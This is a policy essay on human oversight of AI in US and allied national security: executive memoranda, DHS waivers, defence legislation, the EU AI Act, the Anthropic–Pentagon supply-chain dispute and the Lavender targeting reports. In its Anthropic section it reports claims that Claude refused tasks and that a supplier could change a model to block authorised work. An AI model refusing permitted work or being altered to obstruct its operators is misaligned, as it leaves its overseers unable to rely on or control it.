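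In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, note that accountability stays with commanders and agency leaders, and they want Congress to set the limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The criticism is fair to the extent that those laws already bound the agencies, so repeating them added no protection. The change for oversight was the loss of the framework's practices, which no statute required.

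The Defense Department has written a stricter rule for software development. An instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 treats code written by AI as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must review the code before adding it to a program and record which models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Code review can be delayed more easily than a decision about a moving target, which may explain part of the difference, but not why a similar duty to keep records could not apply to targets.

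### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the best-known US rule on human control of weapons. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The department chose the word "appropriate" because it is flexible. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing paper on autonomous weapons, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who studies an area, sets limits on time and place and then activates a weapon may have exercised enough judgement.

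The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before the department starts formal development, and again before it fields them. The officials check, among other things, whether tests show that the weapon works as intended under realistic conditions. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems that operators supervise do not need this approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

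These procedures apply to weapons. Maven is not a weapon, so a targeter can routinely accept its recommendations without the software falling under the senior review. The omission matters because most of the AI that security agencies use is not a weapon either. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news site NOTUS, describes a mistaken US strike on an Iranian girls' school early in the war with Iran, reportedly caused by outdated data that labelled the school a military facility. The report does not establish that AI software proposed the target. If software did propose it, a reviewer who saw the same outdated label would have had little reason to object, however much human judgement the weapon allowed.

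NSPM-11 gave the Defense Department 90 days to update the directive and required a new review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would act too fast, because taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update. He said that he and his colleagues had written the directive to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put human judgement over the use of force into law. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

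The department has publicly described more human control than the directive requires. An official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. But a person can meet the directive's standard by exercising appropriate judgement before activating a weapon that then selects its targets with nobody in the loop.

Meanwhile, in April 2026, the department approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how the armed forces decide what to fire at. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News saw it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. This would take people from in the loop to on the loop.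 The chapter says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the document does not supply them.

The department replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The reply describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. But the assurance covers only decisions the department regards as critical. Doctrine also shapes what officers train for and what software the department buys, so it can change the human role before anyone amends the directive.

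### High-impact AI and the exemption for national security systems

Outside national security systems, the main rule is OMB's M-25-21, which the Trump administration issued in April 2025. It requires special care for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information.

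Agencies must test a high-impact system before they deploy it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and train its operators. They must provide human oversight and a way to intervene, with a fail-safe to limit serious harm where practicable. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal where appropriate. Several police uses, such as identifying suspects with biometrics, count as high-impact unless the agency's chief AI officer determines otherwise.

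The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems. By law, these include systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, but not for routine business such as payroll. Different rules can therefore apply within a single case. The airport software that matches a traveller's name against a watchlist is probably an ordinary civilian system, so OMB's practices apply if officials rely on the match for a significant decision. The intelligence system that helped put her name on the list is exempt. An appeal at the airport may correct a mistaken match between two names, but it will not cover the reasons one of them was considered suspicious.

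MeriTalk reports that Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Directive 139-08 covers the department's intelligence elements and national security systems as well as its civilian ones. The department includes the border agencies, the immigration police and the Transportation Security Administration, so the directive is the most detailed current text that applies to many of the people security agencies search or detain.

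The January 2025 version of the directive required human oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, or that officials used for significant or final agency decisions. Since September 2026, the directive has required oversight only for high-impact uses, which it defines by reference to OMB's definition. Whether a use is high-impact can depend on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Suppose a language model summarises a long file for an officer who decides whether to detain someone. Under the old wording, the agency had to oversee the model because it played a part in a significant decision. Under the new wording, a manager could argue that the officer based the decision on the file and used the summary only for convenience. The manager would be wrong if the officer never opened the file, but someone would have to check the access records to find out.

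DHS kept its ban on relying solely on AI output to arrest, search, seize, impose civil penalties or deny government benefits. Green's criticism of the word "solely" applies here, because an officer can comply with the ban by glancing at a match before searching the traveller. The ban would protect people better if the officer had to record a reason that did not come from the software.

The revision also specifies that support functions such as translation and transcription do not count as relying solely on AI. This is reasonable for most paperwork, since otherwise an officer could hardly use a machine translation of a foreign birth certificate. The rule is less reasonable when the translation is the evidence. If software mistranslates a joke in a text message as a threat and the error leads an officer to make an arrest, the department can still class the software as support.

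### Who may waive the rules

A waiver is an official's written permission to depart from a rule on AI use. Waivers have a legitimate purpose. During a terrorist attack, an agency may need a face-matching tool before anyone can finish the required tests, and a signed waiver at least leaves a record of who allowed it. The US texts differ in how much an official can waive, on what grounds and with whose knowledge.

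Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can waive minimum practices for a particular application after finding in writing that following them would increase the risk to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track each waiver and report it to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary.

The revised DHS directive allows the department's chief AI officer to waive "any requirement" of the directive and of the policies under it, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. The waiver cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy. The January 2025 version had no such provision.

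Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He told FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the officer can lift a prohibition with no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

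The waiver power is more limited for ordinary civilian systems than for national security systems. For civilian systems, M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the DHS officer cannot use the directive to avoid OMB's minimum practices or reporting rules. M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, and NSPM-11 does not prescribe any review of recommendations. The officer must still follow the law and general policy, but little of that policy covers what a reviewer must do. The waiver is therefore easiest to use for the systems outsiders are least likely to hear about. "Relevant officials" could include the privacy office, which would somewhat weaken Bowman's first objection in practice, though a duty to coordinate with that office does not give it a veto.

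The directive still prohibits improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and improper predictions of their emotional state or future behaviour. A current contract shows what may be at stake. In the month the revision took effect, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract. FedScoop reports that the services would make it possible to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens.

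An ICE spokesperson replied that the agency would assess any "SI" in the contract for consistency with the directive, and that governance, documentation and reporting requirements apply. The reply does not address the criticism of the waiver, because a use that the chief AI officer has exempted would also be consistent with the directive. FedScoop reports no reply from the department on that point, and no evidence that the officer has granted such a waiver.

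The White House set tighter terms for a different kind of exception. NSPM-11 tells the heads of security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year, but must personally report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days. DHS could put the same time limit on its own waivers and send a copy of each to its inspector general, while still letting its chief AI officer act quickly.

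### What was due by September 3, 2026

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to three texts that officials had to issue within 90 days, by September 3, 2026: a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and the update of Directive 3000.09.

The department does not seem to have issued a new Directive 3000.09, and news coverage since the deadline mentions none. The 2023 version would remain in force until the department replaces it. It is unclear whether officials have finished the policy for national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for such systems, was to write it with the OMB director, and the committee does not release everything it issues. The public cannot confirm that the annex exists, and could not read it if it does.

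The systems policy matters most for human oversight. According to NSPM-11, it should contain "implementation and reporting requirements" and be as consistent as possible with rules for other systems, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If the policy follows those rules closely, OMB's requirements for testing, training and human intervention could apply to intelligence and military software for the first time under the current administration. The policy could add little to the general duty of controllability if consistency is seldom considered appropriate. Until it takes effect, national security systems have no detailed risk practices that apply to all agencies, because the president rescinded the old framework before its replacement was ready. Individual agencies can still keep their own rules, as DHS has done.

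The two executive orders on AI that Trump signed on September 29, 2026 did not fill this gap. An article by Sue Ghosh Stricklett on RealClearDefense's *Pentagon* page numbers them 14432 and 14434. One of them renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Section 2 of that order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies the new name to agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's main effect on oversight is clerical, since an auditor who searches an agency's files for "artificial intelligence" may now miss a relevant rule. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) points out this risk to companies.

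The other order created America.gov, a website where people can ask questions about federal services and in some cases complete transactions with the help of AI. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) reports that the order's requirements exempt national security-sensitive services that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies handle. Stricklett argues that these orders leave unsettled who may authorise an autonomous agent to act and how far that authority extends.

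### Orders that nobody outside can enforce

Under its final clause, NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its employees. The clause is standard, and the same wording appears in an executive order on data centres reproduced by Counsel Stack. A traveller searched because of a bad match therefore cannot sue on the ground that nobody monitored the software as the memorandum requires. She would have to show that the search violated the Constitution or a statute, and a court could find it lawful even if the agency had ignored the President's instructions on AI.

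An order still has some force inside the government. The president can dismiss an agency head who disregards it, OMB can ask questions at budget time, and an employee can cite it when refusing to approve something. But these checks all depend on officials who may want the AI system to stay in use. A president impatient for results is unlikely to dismiss an agency head for reviewing too few of the system's recommendations.

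An inspector general can compare what an agency did with what the order required without needing an enforceable right. The comparison works well for a duty such as recording test results before deployment, because the inspector general can check whether the record exists. It works less well for controllability. The memorandum requires the ability to monitor a system, and an agency could argue that it had this ability even if its duty officer had not opened the monitoring screen for six months.

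## Using statutes, ministerial rules and contracts instead

A US president can cancel an executive order as easily as sign one. A statute lasts until the legislature changes it, so a president who dislikes it has to ask legislators to vote for a change. A minister's rule is about as easy to change as an order, but the minister answers for it in parliament. A contract binds an agency and its supplier, and either can sue over a breach.

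### What Congress has enacted

Congress puts most of its AI rules for the Defense Department in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 covers waivers of Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapons. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary must send Congress's defence committees "written notification of any waiver" within 30 days of its issue. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may attach a classified annex.

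This duty is now in force as section 130g of title 10 of the US Code. It also covers waivers of "any successor directive", so the department cannot avoid it by replacing the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as the latest of several such duties. The act for 2024 requires the department to brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

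Congress may learn of a waiver up to a month after the department issues it, and the section gives Congress no power to refuse one. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department doesn't have to tell anyone when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, and they suggest that Congress require an update. A larger gap is that the duty to report depends on the directive. If the department decided that fewer weapons needed senior review, it would issue fewer waivers and have less to report. Neither the directive nor the section covers targeting software such as Maven.

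Congress also set a policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, US policy is that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) notes that Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a similar policy in Lima in November 2024.

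The FY2025 NDAA's provision on AI and nuclear weapons is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and prescribes no test, report or penalty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, overstates it by describing it as ensuring that final authorisation remains under human control. The provision concerns how people carry out a president's decision and barely addresses how he reaches it. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and the president ordered a strike because of it, officers who turned their keys by hand would still have performed the positive human actions the provision calls for. The statement did, however, remain in place when Trump rescinded the 2024 framework, which had contained a firmer ban.

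A less conspicuous provision of the act for 2026 orders the department to assess its AI models. A team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer has until June 2027 to write a standard method covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. It then has until January 2028 to apply the method to every major system, defined as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Maven must have far more. The invented unit's system would probably have fewer, even though the unit issues 4,000 recommendations a day. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems will likewise have few users.

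### The bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a system must have for people to exercise that judgment. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control. They must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

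Those records would help an inspector compare what the software proposed with what the operator saw. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so the duty may extend to targeting software. It also bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

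None of this is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate's version failed a procedural vote the same month and has not advanced since. The House text is less detailed, but it would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. In early December, negotiators were close to finishing a compromise, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If Congress does not pass it before January 3, 2027, both bills expire. The human-judgment provisions might return even then, because they largely follow a bill by Senator Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee.

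Legislating is slow, and a detailed statute may also become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting strict rules on weapons lapse after a year or two, so that Congress has to reconsider them. That would make the rules less rigid, but it would also give up some of the permanence that makes a statute worth passing.

A statute also works only if the executive obeys it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has responded to parts of the 2026 act by denying Congress's authority to limit it, or by simply refusing to comply. It concludes that Congress must rely on its control of funding, hearings and, as a last resort, impeachment. Courts are unlikely to help, because it is hard to think of anyone who could sue over a waiver notice that never arrived. The committees might not even know that there was a waiver to report.

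### The EU AI Act and its exclusion of national security

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a more specific duty of human oversight than any US text. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many that police and border agencies use to identify people, assess risks or evaluate evidence. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

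Under the article, these people must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide recommendations. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

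The duty to support overseers is more useful than the duty to make them aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may change little, as Green's evidence on training suggests. A border guard can understand automation bias and still accept a bad match because forty people are waiting behind the traveller. The Act does not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that the guard must catch, but an agency that gave her eight seconds per case would struggle to argue that it had supported her.

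When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a colleague who only countersigns the first person's finding adds no check. EU or national law can lift the requirement if it considers two checks disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the fields where the rule would have applied most.

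Article 2(3) puts intelligence services outside the Act by exempting AI that is marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body carries out the work. A private contractor that sorts intercepts for an intelligence service is therefore also exempt. The exemption covers only exclusive use, so under the Act's preamble a system that is also used for policing, even temporarily, must follow the rules. Article 14 may therefore protect a traveller whom border police stop because of a face match, but the intelligence service that put her photograph on the list has no duties to her under the Act.

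The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the duties will apply to police, border and biometric systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products that already need safety approval from August 2, 2028. Until then, European agencies can use the article as a checklist, but no one can enforce it against them.

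### Britain, Canada and Australia

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires Britain's domestic service MI5, foreign service MI6 and signals agency GCHQ to get warrants for their most intrusive powers, such as intercepting messages and hacking devices. A minister first decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. In an urgent case the service may begin at once, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days, and it lapses if the commissioner refuses to approve it.

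This "double lock" requires approval from a politician and a judge, neither of whom works for the service that wants the warrant. They approve the use of a power, but they don't review what software later recommends. A bulk warrant can let GCHQ collect huge quantities of communications for stated purposes. If a model then ranks those communications for an analyst, the minister and the judge never see the ranking. They could ask about such ranking before approving the warrant, and attach conditions, but they would need to know that the model exists and what its error rate is.

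Another British statute, the Data Protection Act 2018, comes closer to regulating individual decisions. It generally forbids intelligence services from making decisions that significantly affect a person "solely" on the basis of automated processing, with several exceptions, including one for national security. As with the laws Green examined, an agency can also avoid the ban by adding a token human reviewer.

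The British armed forces follow *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936. It requires teams to assess the ethical risks of an AI project and manage them throughout its life. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for this. Government policy also calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive applies across the ministry, including Defence Intelligence, but not to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. Because it is an internal policy, it does not give a person harmed by a strike grounds to sue.

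Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, and has applied since 2019. Before using a system, a department must fill in a public questionnaire, and the answers place the system at one of four levels of impact. The system may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but at the two upper levels people must take part at defined points and a person must make the final decision. The directive covers systems that support an administrative decision as well as those that make it, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official give the final approval. It excludes national security systems, which account for most of what the country's intelligence agencies would use AI for.

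In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's policy on the responsible use of AI in government requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements on how they use AI. A second version, in force since December 2025, added impact assessments for some uses. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. By law, that community includes the spy agencies and the intelligence work of the federal police and the Home Affairs department. Exempt bodies may still adopt parts of the policy if this doesn't compromise national security. The policy therefore binds a visa office in Home Affairs but not an intelligence team in the same department.

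Because of these exemptions, oversight depends mostly on each service's own rules. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a questionnaire about a target-ranking model would help the targets, but this does not explain why a service should be exempt from completing one. An intelligence service could fill in a classified version of the Canadian questionnaire and send it to the minister.

### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

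An AI supplier usually sells its product under a usage policy that restricts what customers may do with it. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, federal contractors have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and Anthropic received its first direct contract with the Defense Department in 2025.

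The two sides fell out over that policy. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under terms written for government, then insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, described wider limits in a CNBC interview relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

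Talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denounced Anthropic on social media. The law firm Willkie's note *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) observes that neither cited any legal authority. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

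The department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as its appeal brief explains (Anthropic, 2026). One, section 3252 of title 10, lets the department exclude suppliers from its own sensitive purchases. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Anthropic's designation under that section on March 26 and struck it down on August 27. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her ruling still allows the department to reject Claude because of Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else.

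The other statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. The case under this statute went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

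Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work the department considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the statute concerns a company's actions, not its motives. They also had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the other statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law addresses (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

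Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies can still use it.

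### Should a supplier limit what a government does?

The government's case begins with Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche's statement that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in CGTN 2026). Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse him funding, but neither can dismiss an AI company's board. A supplier also lacks the classified information that might justify an unusual use. If every supplier of maps, engines and software forbade certain missions, officers would have to check the terms of sale before planning any mission.

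The department also has a practical concern, that a model might refuse an instruction during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the appeals court cited times Claude had supposedly refused tasks, although Anthropic later resolved these problems. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

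That reasoning applies to almost any AI supplier, whatever its terms of use, since all of them train their models and most update them. A buyer can guard against the danger by keeping the old version until it has tested the update. The department also seems to have been slow to act. According to Freedom Bunker, it went on using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Replacing a supplier takes time, so the continued use doesn't prove that the worry was insincere, but it suggests that the danger was not an emergency.

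Anthropic's case is partly about ordinary commerce. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that if a model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government "can just not buy it" (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In its request for a rehearing, the company warned that other US firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, while a Trump-aligned think tank opposed it.

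An "all lawful uses" term protects only as much as the law does, and the department's own lawyers normally decide in the first instance, often in secret, what is lawful. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, so its warnings about reliability deserve attention even from people who think it should have no say in policy. The government can answer that a weak law should be replaced with a better one and that Congress already has a bill before it, though Anthropic could reply that the bill has been stuck since July.

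Much of the disagreement is about whether a supplier is refusing to take part or taking control. A company that states its terms before signing, and loses the contract if the customer dislikes them, leaves the decision with the government. Judge Lin's ruling protects companies that do this. The government has a stronger case against a company that could alter a system soldiers already depend on, because that company would have a power nobody voted to give it. The courts disagree about the label mainly because the appeals court was willing to treat the mere possibility of such a change as a risk.

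Even if Anthropic wins, its two limits would do little to improve the review of recommendations. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not apply to the invented unit, because a person there clicks "accept" before every strike, however quickly. A supplier also cannot easily tell whether a customer with classified networks is keeping to the terms. The limits last only as long as the company wants them and no competitor offers the same capability without them. Anthropic says it had already given up all its limits except these two.

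Contracts could do more for oversight if agencies used them to get what their reviewers and auditors need. The unit's head could require the supplier to hand over test results, announce every update in advance, record the evidence behind each recommendation and let government testers try to make the model fail. None of these terms would restrict what the government may do. They would cost money, and some suppliers would object to revealing how their models work. An agency also has to ask for them before it signs, because once its staff depend on the software, it has much less bargaining power.

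## Choosing which recommendations a person reviews, and how many reviewers that takes

None of the orders, laws and contracts described so far sets a minimum time for a review. The head of the invented unit therefore has to choose one, and the choice determines how many staff the unit needs:

reviewers needed = recommendations per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer has per day

The unit has 4,000 recommendations to review each day, and each reviewer has six hours a day to review them. If a review takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can open the original footage, check its date and look up the address in another database, but the unit needs 800 hours of work a day from 134 reviewers. If a review takes 20 seconds, the total falls to about 22 hours and 4 reviewers are enough, but each has time only to read the recommendation and click.

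An agency should list the checks a reviewer must make, time them, and then request the staff to do them. If its budget is fixed, it will be tempted to start with the number of reviewers it can afford and divide their time among the recommendations. With 20 reviewers, the unit could spend 1.8 minutes on each recommendation, regardless of how long it takes to check a target.

The 134 reviewers are only those working on a given day. If the unit operates every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, it needs to employ 223.

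### Peaks, absences and deadlines

At 12 minutes per recommendation, 134 reviewers can handle 4,020 a day, 20 more than the 4,000 that arrive. If an enemy offensive produces 6,000 in one day, 1,980 will still be waiting that evening, and the reviewers will need 99 days to clear them with a spare capacity of 20 a day. If 13 reviewers fall ill, the other 121 can handle only 3,630 a day, so the queue grows by 370 every day until their colleagues return. With 150 reviewers, the unit would clear the backlog from the same offensive in three days.

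When recommendations have a fixed deadline, the unit can't leave them waiting in a queue. If it must decide all 6,000 on the day they arrive, its 134 reviewers have about 8 minutes for each, or about 7 if 13 reviewers are ill. Shorter deadlines are even harder to meet. If the unit spreads its staff over 24 hours, about 33 people are reviewing at any moment, and together they can handle 167 recommendations an hour. If 500 arrive in an hour and each expires within the next hour, the unit needs 100 people reviewing at once.

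The unit's head has to decide in advance what happens to a recommendation that nobody reviews in time. If it lapses, a real missile launcher may get away. If it takes effect, the reviewers are on the loop rather than in it, and the unit reviews the smallest share of recommendations when it is busiest.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The figure of 20 seconds comes from the war in Gaza. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers described a system, also called Lavender, that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The rating estimated how likely a person was to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that, at its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

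One of the officers, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the machine had made a mistake. According to the officers, confirming that the target was male was the only check on the identity of a supposed junior militant, although someone also had to estimate how many bystanders a strike would kill.

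At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, which is a day's work for 35 of the invented unit's reviewers. At 12 minutes each, they take 7,400 hours, or a day's work for 1,234 reviewers. But a shortage of staff may not fully explain why officers spent only 20 seconds on each check. B. said he did "dozens" of these checks a day, and even 60 would have taken him only 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, but the officers gave different reasons. They said that superiors kept demanding more targets and that the machine had "proven itself".

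About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists, according to the officers. If the sample contained 400 people, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%, so the sample measured the average fairly well. But an error rate of 10% among 37,000 people means 3,700 mistakes, and the sample could not show which people had been misidentified. The check on the target's sex would also miss the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his brother.

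The measurement also applied only to the cutoff rating the army was using at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. He also said that when the army defined Hamas operatives more broadly, the machine began flagging police officers and civil defence workers.

In a statement last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) denies this account. It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under IDF procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

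Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison on an international law blog, finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software gathers the data and a person then takes over, but they differ on whether that person analysed anything. The army's statement sets out what its rules require, while the officers described what they say they did in the first weeks of the war. +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported, but a second outlet using the same unnamed sources adds only limited confirmation. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many targets they rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the army's statement includes neither.

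### A thousand targets in a day

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East, began its campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. It hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 targets, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. That is about 460 a day over the first 13 days and 380 a day over the first 29.

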